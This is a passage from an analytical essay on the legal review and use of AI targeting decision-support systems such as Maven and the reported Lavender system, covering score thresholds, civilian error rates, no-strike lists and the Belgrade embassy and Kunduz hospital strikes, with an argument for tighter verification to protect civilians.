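Before a new weapon reaches a commander, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a new missile, government lawyers would ask whether crews can aim it accurately enough to hit a military target rather than the houses around it. The United States is not bound by Article 36, but it has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

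Whether Article 36 covers AI decision-support systems is disputed. Opponents argue that the software only supplies information and injures nobody, and that if a program that proposes targets needed a review, maps and spreadsheets would seem to need one too. A US Army regulation defines weapons as devices intended to injure people or damage property, together with the components they need to operate. A Tomahawk can fly without Maven, so Maven does not clearly fit this definition.

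The argument in favour starts from "means or method of warfare", which is broader than "weapon". A method of warfare is a way of fighting, and an army that uses software to choose what to attack is arguably fighting in a new way. A sensible test is whether the software affects which people and places the army attacks. A system that ranks buildings as targets does this, while a map that shows all buildings equally does not do so by itself. This reading fits the article's purpose better than one that exempts software because it does not directly cause physical damage, though states have not agreed on it.

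According to Völkerrechtsblog, the Article 57 duty to verify each target also requires commanders to assess whether the software and its data are reliable enough for the attack in question. This requirement applies however the dispute over what Article 36 covers is resolved.

A commander needs both a legal review of the system and a check that its data are current. A government's lawyers can find that a system is lawful in principle, but they cannot know whether the file on a particular building will be current two years later. The commander can ask about that file but usually has no way to examine how the developers trained the model.

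### When the model or the supplier changes

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, but it is unclear whether a retrained model counts as new. In a 2006 guide, the ICRC advised states to review weapons again after any modification that alters their function. By that test, changing the screen colours needs no new review. Retraining that changes which people or buildings the system proposes as targets may need one, and replacing the entire model should need one.

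A full legal review of every weekly update would be unworkable. Lawyers could instead approve a system for a stated use and within a stated error rate, such as finding launchers in open country while mistaking no more than 0.5% of civilian trucks for launchers. Testers would run the same tests after each update, and lawyers would review the system again if it exceeded a limit or if the army wanted to use it for something else. A model that keeps learning during operations has no fixed version to test, so the army would have to freeze it between updates.

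Two versions with the same error rate are not interchangeable if they make different mistakes. Suppose the old and new versions each wrongly mark 20 of 4,000 civilian trucks, but only five of those trucks are the same. Operators may have learned to distrust the old version's marks on water tankers, but that experience will not help them if the new version more often mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers. Testers should therefore compare the versions case by case and tell operators which mistakes are new.

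Scores may change as well. A threshold of 0.9 that produced 400 proposals a week with the old model might produce 900 with the new one, because the new model gives higher scores to the same evidence. Staff have to recheck the calibration and reset the threshold before they rely on the new scores. New written instructions for a language model or a new data source can also change the proposals even when the model stays the same, so staff have to test these changes too.

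A change of supplier, such as the replacement of Claude in Maven, makes all of this harder. The safest way to switch is to run both models on the same incoming intelligence for a few weeks, with only the old one feeding the target list, while investigators examine cases where the models disagree. The army also needs a tested fallback, because a political decision or contract dispute can remove a model at short notice. If no tested version is available, analysts have to work without the model and commanders have to accept a slower campaign.

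### What a usable answer looks like

Before relying on a list of 1,000 buildings, a commander might be told the following. Within the past month, analysts have compared new images of 940 of the buildings with the images used for the original records. The other 60 records have expired, and the software has blocked them. In a random sample of records from the area, about 10% of sites changed use per year, so the staff recheck each building every five weeks. They will also check every building again within 24 hours of the strike. The model was trained on images up to March 2025, and the version in use passed its last test, on images from this area, three weeks ago. Nobody has changed the model, its instructions or its data sources since then.

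For any building, the commander should also be able to see when somebody last observed it, what they saw and which other source supports the assessment. If two sources appear to agree, the staff should have traced each one back to its original observation.

If nobody can supply an observation date, the commander should treat the record as too old to justify an attack, however recent its entry date. Analysts can still use it to decide where to look, but the army should not attack until someone has confirmed what the site is now. The limit is stricter for a vehicle or a person, and the attack should wait until the army has current information on the target's location.

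If the age of the training data is unknown, the commander should limit the system to kinds of targets on which it has passed recent local tests. If the model has changed since its last test, the staff should independently confirm every proposal until testers have evaluated the new version. If there are more proposals than the staff can check this way, the headquarters should strike fewer targets.

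## Which errors the system is set to favour

The software proposes someone as a target when their score is above a set threshold. Depending on that threshold, the same software searching the same up-to-date records of a city can list 1,100 people or 2,800. Raising the threshold keeps more civilians off the list but also misses more fighters. No threshold lists every fighter and no civilians, because some civilians look more like fighters in the data than some fighters do.

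Someone always chooses the threshold, even if it was a programmer who typed in a default value years before the war.

### A strict and a loose setting

In the earlier calculations for the invented city, where 2,000 of 100,000 residents are fighters, the software marked 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians. Suppose the army raises the threshold until the software marks only 50% of fighters and 0.1% of civilians.

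| Setting | Fighters marked | Fighters missed | Civilians marked | Civilian share of those marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 9% |
| Loose | 1,800 | 200 | 980 | 35% |
| Added by loosening | 800 | – | 882 | 52% |

A commander deciding whether to loosen the setting should look at the bottom row, which covers only the 1,682 people whom the looser setting adds. More than half of them are civilians. The 35% figure for the whole loose list makes the change look better than it is, because it includes the 1,098 people whom the software would have marked anyway.

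The strict setting classifies 98.9% of residents correctly and the loose one 98.8%, although the loose one marks ten times as many civilians. A developer who chose the threshold by overall accuracy alone could easily have picked either.

The effect of loosening the threshold also depends on how many of the residents are fighters. If 20,000 of the 100,000 residents were fighters, the same change would add 8,000 fighters and 720 civilians. If only 200 were, it would add 80 fighters and about 900 civilians. A threshold can therefore be defensible in one district but not in the next, so a single threshold for a whole theatre of war is hard to justify.

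### The threshold as a precaution

Wolf treats a stricter threshold as one of the precautions that Article 57 may require. In his example, if the army marks only people who show every sign on the software's list, one in 100 of them is a civilian, and the army misses half of the armed group's members. If it also marks people who show 90% of the signs, it finds more members but marks more civilians. Wolf says the commander must quantify both effects and decide whether the stricter threshold is feasible.

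In the invented city, moving from the loose setting to the strict one keeps 882 civilians off the list and leaves 800 more fighters unmarked. Neither number is a count of deaths, because reviewers may reject some of the civilians the loose setting lists, and the army may find some of the unmarked fighters by other means, such as patrols or informants. The harm to the army also depends on what the 800 fighters are doing, since failing to find 800 people firing rockets at a town is much worse for it than failing to find 800 part-time guards.

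Wolf adds that this comparison need not follow the proportionality rule. He also says that an army may refuse a precaution because of its military disadvantages only if the attack would meet the minimum requirements of distinction without that precaution.

### The rule on doubt

That limit matters here because the treaty's rule on doubt has no exception for military cost. Each person the loose setting adds is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. If the army knows nothing else about that person, there is obvious doubt, and the presence of 800 fighters in the same group does not remove it.

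Wolf's weighing therefore applies only to thresholds strict enough to satisfy the rule on doubt. An army may choose one of these that finds more fighters, but it may not use military disadvantage to justify a threshold that leaves real doubt about the people it marks.

Even the strict setting does not clearly satisfy the rule on doubt. On average, 9% of the people it marks are civilians, but the share is probably higher among those who scored just above the threshold. The rule protects individuals, so an average for the whole list does not show that a particular person near the threshold is a fighter. An army would have a better argument that the setting complies under the British reading, which covers only substantial doubt.

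The rule on doubt restricts attacks but not investigations, so the army could use the loose setting to choose whom to investigate and require separate evidence before attacking anyone. The check described earlier confirms 90% of real fighters and wrongly confirms 5% of civilians. If it really is independent, it shrinks the strict list to 900 fighters and five civilians, and the loose list to 1,620 fighters and 49 civilians. Loosening the setting then adds 720 fighters and 44 civilians, so about 6% of the added names are civilians instead of 52%. Judging a threshold therefore requires knowing what happens to a name after the software proposes it. Andersin similarly argues that the right threshold for face recognition depends partly on whether a person supervises the system.

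### What numbers cannot settle

Suppose attacking a civilian by mistake is k times as bad as failing to attack a fighter. If the scores are well calibrated, the army should mark a person only if the probability that he is a fighter exceeds k / (k + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 90% if attacking a civilian is nine times as bad, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad.

The value of k is hard to set because no test of the software can measure it and the law does not specify it. It also changes from case to case, because one fighter may be about to launch a missile while another has not left his house for a month. Some scholars of the law of armed conflict therefore object to turning these judgements into numbers. They argue that the judgements call for experience, good faith and attention to the particular case, and that numbers leave out harms that are hard to count,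 such as displacement and mental injury. A commander who sees a percentage on the screen may also feel that the hard part of the decision is already over.

This objection is right about k, but the software still needs a threshold to run, and any threshold implies some value of k. An officer who sets it at 90% is acting as though attacking one civilian were as bad as missing nine fighters, whether or not he has thought about it. It is better to calculate the consequences and ask a responsible person to defend them. The calculation can show that a setting is unacceptable, as the 52% figure does, but not that an attack on a particular person is lawful.

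### The reported use of Lavender

The most detailed public account of an army changing such a threshold during a war concerns Lavender, and Israel disputes it. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in Gaza.

Before October 2023, the officers said, the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior, and only after a long investigation of each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, it extended the home bombings to every member of the group's military wing. It did not know who most of the junior members were, so it turned to Lavender, software trained on the characteristics of known militants. Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants.

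About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak, the list had 37,000 names.

The number of targets changed with the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the army also used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and the software then proposed police officers and civil defence workers as targets.

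B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male, often by listening to a voice. The army assumed that the military wings had no women, so it treated any woman on the list as a mistake. This check could not catch a civilian man listed by mistake. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed in his place. A stricter threshold would not have prevented these deaths either, because the militant's score was high and the army was following the wrong person.

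Some officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grief and anger do affect judgement, but it supports Lavender only if Lavender made fewer mistakes than the soldiers would have, and nobody has published that comparison. Another officer said that investigating junior militants individually was not worth the time, and that the army had to accept some mistaken attacks. This resembles Wolf's weighing without its lower limit, because the officer used the army's need to save time to justify attacking people whose status remained in doubt.

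### What the 10% error figure means

Staff reportedly drew the sample from people Lavender had already marked, so the 10% is a false discovery rate (the share of marked people who were misidentified), and the earlier estimate of about 3,700 misidentified people on a list of 37,000 holds. The same errors give a false positive rate of only about 0.16%, because that rate is calculated over all of Gaza's civilians.

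The true error rate could easily have been higher than 10%. Sampling error is a small part of the problem. If the sample had 300 people, the true rate was probably between 7% and 14%. What the staff counted as correct matters more. Abraham says in one passage that they checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the 10% were not in its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed many civilians, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a lawful target. If the staff counted such people as correct, the share of civilians on the list was above 10%.

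The most serious difficulty is that the threshold can move, and an error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one. In the invented city, the civilian share is 9% at the strict setting, close to the figure reported for Lavender, and 35% at the looser setting. No public evidence shows how far the Israeli army lowered its threshold or whether anyone took a new sample afterwards.

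### Israel's denial

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a public explanation updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that Lavender is not a list of people the army may attack, and that a person's inclusion cannot be the sole basis for targeting him. The IDF says an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides on each strike. In its reply to the *Guardian*, which also published the officers' claims, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one.

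That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In footage that Abraham obtained, the officer describes a system that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He says, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and stresses that people make the final decisions. The lecture makes the claims about scores and thresholds more credible, but it took place before the war and does not show how officers used such a system during it.

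Elliott suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the two accounts are partly compatible. The army describes what its tools are for and what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did under pressure. Elliott notes that the army has not explicitly denied the 20-second checks. Elliott's reading is plausible because the army's public explanation is mostly about what the rules permit, and people sometimes break rules.

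Elliott's other evidence is weaker. He points out that the air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour, which seems too fast for careful review. But that period ended more than a week before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists for general use, so the figure is weak evidence about Lavender. A former military lawyer also objected, in a comment under the article, that Elliott relied too heavily on unnamed sources, who may have been biased or seen only part of the process.

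The army told the *Washington Post*, whose report the NZ Herald carried, that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The army's explanation gives no error rates that could settle this. It also doesn't mention scores or a threshold, even to deny that Lavender has them.

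Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' claims, and *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody has independently audited the 10% figure. It is also unknown how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, how many of those were civilians, and who authorised each change of threshold.

The argument has continued. In September 2026, the German site netzpolitik.org published *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about an analysis that found Lavender in breach of the law of war. On 30 November, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argued that AI had made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The method was very probably unlawful if the officers' account is accurate, because the army attacked people while knowing that about one in ten was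 misidentified and checking little more than their sex. If Lavender was a research tool, as the army says, its error rate mattered much less. The public evidence favours the officers' claim that there was a threshold. Six anonymous witnesses gave consistent accounts of how the army used it, while the official denial gives no figures.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

Even when the same threshold applies to everyone, errors can fall mainly on certain groups. One cause is unrepresentative training data. Wolf imagines software that learns from a conflict in which most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. It may learn to treat the first group's appearance or dress as a sign of being a fighter. If the army then uses it in a region where civilians also belong to the first group, it will wrongly identify many of them as fighters.

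Labels can have the same effect. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry under the label "Hamas operative". Software trained this way learns to treat a rescue worker's communication habits as those of a militant, so it will give high scores to other civilians with similar habits. A stricter threshold may not help, because rescue workers could be among the highest scorers.

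The same sign can also mean different things in different groups, as a change of phone or address does among displaced people, and words can be just as ambiguous. The Jerusalem Post reported that Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and that an internal Israeli audit found a system was misreading conversations that included the word. This error would put a fruit seller at more risk than a teacher, because the fruit seller would use the word more often.

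The loose setting in the invented city could produce these results:

| Group | Civilians | Civilians marked | Fighters marked | Civilian share of those marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced people | 10,000 | 540 (5.4%) | 90 | 86% |
| Everyone else | 88,000 | 440 (0.5%) | 1,710 | 20% |
| Whole city | 98,000 | 980 (1%) | 1,800 | 35% |

Displaced people are about a tenth of the civilians but more than half of those wrongly marked. Men can be at similar risk. If the software marks only adult men, and they are a quarter of civilians, then wrongly marking 1% of all civilians means wrongly marking 4% of those men.

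To find such differences, testers need enough people known to be civilians from each group. If they test the software on 1,000 displaced civilians and 1,000 other civilians, they would expect about 54 false positives among the displaced and five among the others, which is a clear difference. With 50 of each, they would expect about three and none, which could easily be chance. They should choose groups in the area whose way of living or working resembles the signs the software looks for, such as displaced families, police officers, rescue workers and relatives of fighters.

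Testers can also copy a civilian's record, change only the number of times he replaced his phone, and see whether his score crosses the threshold. If that change alone pushes many civilians over the threshold, phone replacement has too much weight in the score. Testers should also change the phone, address and contacts together, because displacement changes all three at once.

Neither test will reveal labelling errors if the test set contains the same errors. Analysts and lawyers should re-examine a random sample of the people labelled as fighters in the training data, using the army's legal definition of a lawful target. If 80 of 500 turn out to be police officers or rescue workers, the developers have to correct the labels and retrain the model before anyone discusses the threshold.

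Making the false positive rate equal for every group would solve only part of the problem. If the software marked 1% of civilians and 90% of fighters in both groups, 53% of the displaced people it marked would still be civilians, compared with 34% of everyone else it marked, because fighters are rarer among the displaced. The army can set a higher threshold for displaced people, stop using the signs that displacement affects, or refuse to propose anyone from that group without separate evidence. With any of these choices, the army will miss some fighters who hide among the displaced. But when 86% of the displaced people marked are civilians, a mark on a displaced person is much weaker evidence than the same mark on anyone else, and officers who see only the score cannot know this.

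### Who should set the threshold

The threshold determines how many civilians the army will accept marking to find more fighters, so the commander responsible for the campaign should choose it, with advice from lawyers and the people who tested the system. The supplier can explain what each setting does but should not choose one. The officers who produce the lists should not choose one either, especially if their superiors judge them by the number of targets they supply.

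The Lavender account shows that such decisions can be made far down the hierarchy. One officer told Abraham that, because the number of attacks had fallen, he had on his own initiative added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked targets to their homes. He later thought this was a serious decision, and that such decisions had not been made at high levels.

A senior commander cannot set a separate threshold for every district each morning, so a workable rule would let any unit raise the threshold but allow only the commander to lower it. Good reasons for lowering it include a new test that found fewer errors than expected, or a new and reliable second check. A shortage of targets is not a good reason. If no one else scores above the threshold, the most likely explanations are that the remaining fighters are hard to find or that there are fewer than the army believed. In either case,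 the next names on the list will include more civilians.

The army should record each change to the threshold before it takes effect. The entry should give the old and new values, the area, the model version, the reason, the name of the person who decided and an expiry date. It should also state how many more fighters and civilians the testers expect the software to mark. Every proposal should show the person's score and the threshold at the time, so an investigator can later tell which names were added because the threshold was lowered. When the army raises the threshold again, it should remove those names from the list unless separate evidence supports them.

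A register of threshold values would still leave out some changes. If the army broadens its definition of a fighter and retrains the model, the threshold can stay at 80 while thousands more people score above it. The commander should therefore hear about any change to the definition, labels or model that lengthens or shortens the list by more than a set amount, such as 5%.

After lowering the threshold, staff should investigate a random sample of the people newly added to the list. A sample of the whole list would mostly contain people who were already on it. In the invented city, such a sample would give an estimate of 35% civilians, but 52% of the newly added people are civilians.

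### What the commander should be told

The commander might receive this report for the invented city. The threshold for proposing an attack is 90. At that threshold, the system marked about half of the known fighters and 0.1% of the known civilians in last month's test on local cases, so the list should contain about 1,000 fighters and 100 civilians. Lowering the threshold to 70 would add about 800 fighters and 880 civilians. Analysts investigate people who score between 70 and 90, and the software does not let anyone propose a strike on them until the analysts have found independent evidence. The error rate is much higher among displaced people, so the same restriction applies to them at any score. The commander approved these settings three weeks ago, and nobody has changed them or the definition of a fighter since.

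This information lets the commander defend choosing 90 over 70, but it does not justify attacking all 1,100 people on the list, because about one in eleven is a civilian and the score alone cannot show which. Each attack still needs further evidence about the person.

If nobody can say what the threshold is or how many civilians it puts on the list, the army should treat every name as a lead, however high the scores. If someone has lowered the threshold since the last test, the error rate for the added names is unknown, and the army should not act on them until staff have investigated a sample. If nobody has tested error rates by group, officers need separate evidence for anyone from a group that the software could plausibly confuse with fighters. If the threshold has been falling because headquarters wants more targets, the commander should restore the last tested value and accept a shorter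 list.

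## How protected people and places are excluded

Software that looks for signs of military activity may give a military hospital a very high score, because soldiers, army vehicles and military phones come and go there all day. Raising the score threshold will therefore not reliably keep the hospital off a target list. An army needs separate ways to exclude such places, as well as protected people like medics and prisoners.

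The law gives some people and places special protection on top of the ordinary protection that every civilian and civilian object has. It covers some members of the armed forces, such as medics and wounded soldiers, whom the enemy could otherwise attack. Hospitals and cultural sites also lose their protection less easily than ordinary civilian objects do. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British campaign group Article 36, lists the fighters whom attackers must spare: those in the enemy's power, those who are defenceless because they are unconscious, shipwrecked, wounded or sick, and those who have clearly shown that they intend to surrender.

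| Who or what | How protection ends |
|---|---|
| Medical staff, hospitals and ambulances, including military ones | They commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their medical work. A hospital must first receive a warning. |
| Cultural property, such as museums and historic monuments | It becomes a military objective and military necessity leaves no real alternative to attacking it. |
| Wounded, surrendering or captured fighters | They commit a hostile act or try to escape. |
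| Ordinary civilians | They take a direct part in the fighting, and only while they do so. |
| Ordinary civilian objects, such as homes and most schools | They become military objectives, for example because fighters store weapons there. |

Firing from a hospital roof is an act harmful to the enemy, but treating wounded fighters or posting armed guards to protect the patients is not. Under the First Geneva Convention, a hospital loses protection only if it ignores a warning, which must set a reasonable time limit "in all appropriate cases". Lawyers commonly read those words as allowing soldiers under fire from a hospital to respond without delay.

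The tests described earlier can count an identification as correct even when the person has special protection. If software marks a wounded man as a member of an armed group and he is one, the tester counts a correct answer, although attacking him would be unlawful. The same happens when software recognises a uniform worn by a medic. Testers therefore need a separate label for people who belong to the enemy's forces but are not lawful targets.

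### What goes on a no-strike list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is an instruction to all American forces on how to compile and use lists of places they must not attack. Procedures may have changed since then.

Every site in the American intelligence database has a code for its function, and staff begin a list of protected sites by searching for certain codes. The core set includes hospitals, civilian schools, refugee camps, prisons, religious and cultural sites, embassies, aid organisations, dams and nuclear power stations. The commander responsible for the region approves the list. Staff compare it with the target list whenever either one changes, and they must check each target against the latest list of protected sites before an attack.

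Under the instruction, forces also may not normally attack homes, markets or ordinary power stations. The core search leaves these places out, so a list built from its codes alone would contain no apartment blocks.

A clinic or school inside a military base needs its own record and its own outline on the map. Staff must assume that it is in protected use unless they confirm otherwise. This rule matters because software trained to recognise bases may treat everything inside the fence as one target.

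People hardly appear on the list. The automated search covers sites with map coordinates, and staff have to enter any protected individuals by hand.

### Buffers and emblems

Staff check the list for the target itself and for places in the area around it, called a buffer, so that they don't miss a hospital next door. The buffer's size should depend on how far the weapon can cause harm and how accurate the list's coordinates are. If fragments can injure people 200 metres away and a listed position may be wrong by 30 metres, the buffer has to reach at least 230 metres.

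The list also needs the outline of each site. If it records a hospital complex 300 metres long as a single point in the middle, a search within 100 metres of a target at one end would find nothing, even though the target is part of the hospital. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for outlines and require the same accuracy for protected sites as for targets.

A listed site within the buffer does not automatically rule out an attack. The proportionality rule still applies, and the commander can reduce the expected harm to civilians by choosing a smaller weapon or another time of day. In its targeting doctrine, NATO (2016) asks planners to take particular care near places on the no-strike list. The United States entered a reservation to that paragraph because it derives the duty to limit civilian harm from proportionality rather than distinction. American forces have their own detailed procedure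 for estimating that harm.

Under the 2015 instruction, images of the area used for that estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander grants a waiver and intelligence shows no sign of change. Officials reportedly used images about seven years old for the Minab school, which would far exceed both limits. The instruction sets no such age limit for entries on the no-strike list.

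Protective emblems, such as the red cross and red crescent, can reveal protected sites that are missing from the list. *A next-generation protective emblem* describes other ways to signal protection, including flags that show up on infrared cameras, lights, radio signals, radar beacons and sending a site's GPS position to the warring parties. An emblem signals protection but does not create it, so a hospital does not lose its protection for lacking one. Software that looks for a red cross in colour images will miss it in thermal images unless the cross was made to show up in infrared.

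### Blocks, warnings and overrides

When a proposed target is on the list or close to a listed site, the software can block the proposal or only warn the officer. It makes sense to block any proposal whose aim point is inside a listed site's outline, and to warn when a listed site is within the buffer. In a dense city, 400 of 1,000 proposed targets might be near a listed site and only five inside one. Blocking all 400 would push officers to override blocks routinely, but if the software blocks only the five, a senior commander has time to look at each.

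The American instruction's rules on changing a site's status would work as a software block, although the instruction does not describe one. Before forces attack a listed site that has lost its protection, the command must take it off the no-strike list, give it a second code that marks its hostile use, and put it on the target list. Only the regional commander or a designated representative may approve the change, unless a higher authority decides otherwise. The command must record the date, the time and the reason.

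Forces may skip the target list in two situations: when troops are taking fire from the site, and when a strike is urgent and intelligence confirms that the site has a military use. The first exception is easy to justify, but the second is riskier because a headquarters that wants hundreds of strikes a day can come to regard most of them as urgent. Even an urgent strike requires confirmed intelligence, so a high score from the software should not be enough.

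The record also needs more than a date and a reason. For a hospital, it should state what someone saw there and when, who warned the staff, how long they had to respond, who lifted the block and when the block returns. It needs a return time because fighters may leave the next day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff only recommend periodic reviews of a site that has lost protection. They also say commands should work to have the site's no-strike record deleted if it shows no sign of returning to its old use after 12 months. A hospital that reopened after the deletion would have no entry until somebody added it again.

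An army should keep sites that have lost protection separate from restricted targets, which are lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. If the screen shows a hospital and a restricted radar station with the same symbol, staff may start to think of the hospital as a target they only need permission to attack.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Official findings on two mistaken American strikes show how the list can fail. Both strikes happened before Project Maven began, so the findings are evidence about lists, not AI.

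On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. Pickering gave China the official US explanation in *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17* (1999). George Tenet, the CIA's director, gave Congress a similar account in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

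The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought military supplies. An intelligence officer had its street address but not its coordinates, and estimated its position from building numbers on parallel streets. This method gives only a rough location, and it led to the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

Staff then searched for protected sites near those coordinates. Every database they used, including what Pickering called the "no hit list", still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. A correct entry would have exposed the mistake at once, because the coordinates were the embassy's. A buffer around the old address could not have made up for the wrong entry, because it would have needed a four-mile radius, covering about 130 square kilometres.

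Pickering admitted that officials had not built the target and no-hit databases independently, so both had the same old address. One later review compared the target's coordinates with data from the same analyst, so it could only confirm the error. According to the CIA, the databases existed "to catalog targets not non-targets", and agencies often cut updates first when resources were short.

The embassy's real address was in the phone book, American officials had visited the building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the right location. Nobody asked where the embassy was because they were not looking for one. One intelligence officer suspected that the target was the wrong building and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. He did not know it was an embassy either, and his doubts never reached senior commanders.

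This account comes from the government that dropped the bombs, and Chinese officials were "underwhelmed" by it, according to Time's *Trying to Build Bridges in China, but Burning Others*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a summary of the American explanation, which confirms what Pickering said but not that it was true. Still, the admissions about the databases are more credible because they are specific and embarrassing to the agencies that made them. Afterwards, the United States required its agencies to report whenever an embassy moved or opened, and said it would ask other governments to help locate their buildings.

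### The hospital in Kunduz

The medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF) had given American officials the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and they had entered the hospital correctly on the no-strike list. An AC-130 gunship still attacked it on 3 October 2015. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the crew had no ready access to the list during the strike.

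According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), the aircraft that struck the hospital had taken off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent, so the crew had not prepared properly. On the way, a communications system failed, and the crew could no longer receive updates from several headquarters. The intended target was a Taliban-held building about 400 metres from the hospital. The hospital roughly matched the description the crew had received, and they could not readily see any emblem on it in the dark.

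The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. At about 2:19, American officials began receiving calls that the hospital was under attack, but the firing continued until about 2:38. The investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured, and MSF later raised the death toll to 42.

The hospital had done nothing to lose its protection. According to Doctors Without Borders, the investigators acknowledged that there were no armed fighters inside and no fire from the compound. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but the military did not call this a war crime because those personnel had not known they were firing on a hospital. The charity disputes that intent is the right test.

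Checking the Taliban-held building against even a perfect list at headquarters would not have prevented this strike, because the crew was aiming at a different building. The check has to cover wherever the weapon is aimed, until it is fired. Afterwards, CENTCOM (2016) announced that aircraft now carried the list in their own systems, so that crews would depend less on communications after take-off. This addresses the failure directly, provided someone loads a recent copy and the aircraft alerts the crew without their having to look up the building.

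U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) also recommended a standing procedure for how units should use the no-strike list and which intelligence system they should rely on. American forces had been fighting in Afghanistan for 14 years by then. The commander rejected some of the investigators' other findings as unrelated to the immediate cause, so the approved findings may leave out wider problems.

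### Sites and people that lists miss

Some protected sites never get onto a list. If planners have no target list or search area, the American instruction tells them to list sites in the national capital first, then in regional capitals, then in other cities by size, with places of under 20,000 people last. A village clinic may therefore be missing when the war starts. Hospitals may also refuse to share their coordinates because they fear an attack. The instruction sensibly lets commands add a site before they have verified it, since omitting a hospital can do its patients far more harm than a mistaken entry does to an army.

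Ambulances, mobile clinics and families sheltering in a warehouse are harder still, because the list would need updating every day or even every hour.

A list of protected people cannot cover fighters who are out of the fight, because their protection depends on their condition at that moment. Suppose the software proposes a fighter as a target at noon and a commander approves the strike at one. If the fighter is badly wounded at two, the army may not attack him for as long as he is out of the fight. His file, phone and score are unchanged, so only somebody who can see him or has heard what happened can stop the attack.

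Critics of autonomous weapons argue that AI cannot reliably tell wounded or surrendering people from active fighters. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* disputes this, partly because the critics treat reliability as a simple measure. That objection is partly right. Software might recognise raised hands in clear daylight video but misjudge a man lying still in a thermal image, so testers should report the two results separately. But a wounded man may look much like one taking cover, and better software cannot recover information the sensor never captured.

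### Minimally-just autonomy

An Australian proposal called "minimally-just autonomy" would make recognising protected people and places the first task of military AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, traces the idea to a 2018 paper from a defence research centre and UNSW Canberra. The system has to recognise and avoid attacking protected objects and people who signal surrender, but it does not have to work out who is a lawful target. Galliott, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argues that fears of speculative future AI have held back this kind of improvement to the weapons armies already have.

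The proposal is about weapons, but the same recogniser could check the output of a decision-support system. In the invented city, the loose setting marked 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians. If 20 of those civilians were medics in clearly marked ambulances, a recogniser that detects 90% of visible emblems would block 18 of them. If it also wrongly blocked 3% of everyone else on the list, staff would have to recheck about 83 names, which is a small amount of work to spare 18 medics.

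Fighters can illegally paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry, and a system that always obeyed the emblem would reward them for it. Ignoring emblems would be worse. If one marked vehicle in 20 were a fake, an army that attacked them all would hit 19 real medical vehicles for every fake one. Decision-support software can block a proposed attack while a person looks for evidence of misuse, such as soldiers unloading shells, though the delay may let some fighters escape. With an autonomous weapon, nobody is there to make that check, so the risk of misuse is a stronger objection to always obeying the emblem.

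A more serious weakness is that the recogniser covers so few civilians. After it has removed the 18 medics, 962 civilians are still on the list, because nothing about them marks them as protected. The law defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective, so an army needs evidence that a building is a lawful target. The building's absence from a no-strike list is not such evidence. In a city of 40,000 buildings with 300 on the no-strike list, almost all of the other 39,700 are probably civilian too. If the screen shows a green tick after the search, an officer may read it as permission to attack. A message such as "no listed site within 300 metres, list updated yesterday" would be harder to misread.

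The proposal is therefore worth adopting as an extra safeguard, but it is a poor substitute for verifying each target. It also has not become an operational rule in Australia. According to The Cove, published Australian doctrine still has no standard for commanders who authorise strikes that AI recommends.

### Testing the exclusions before a campaign

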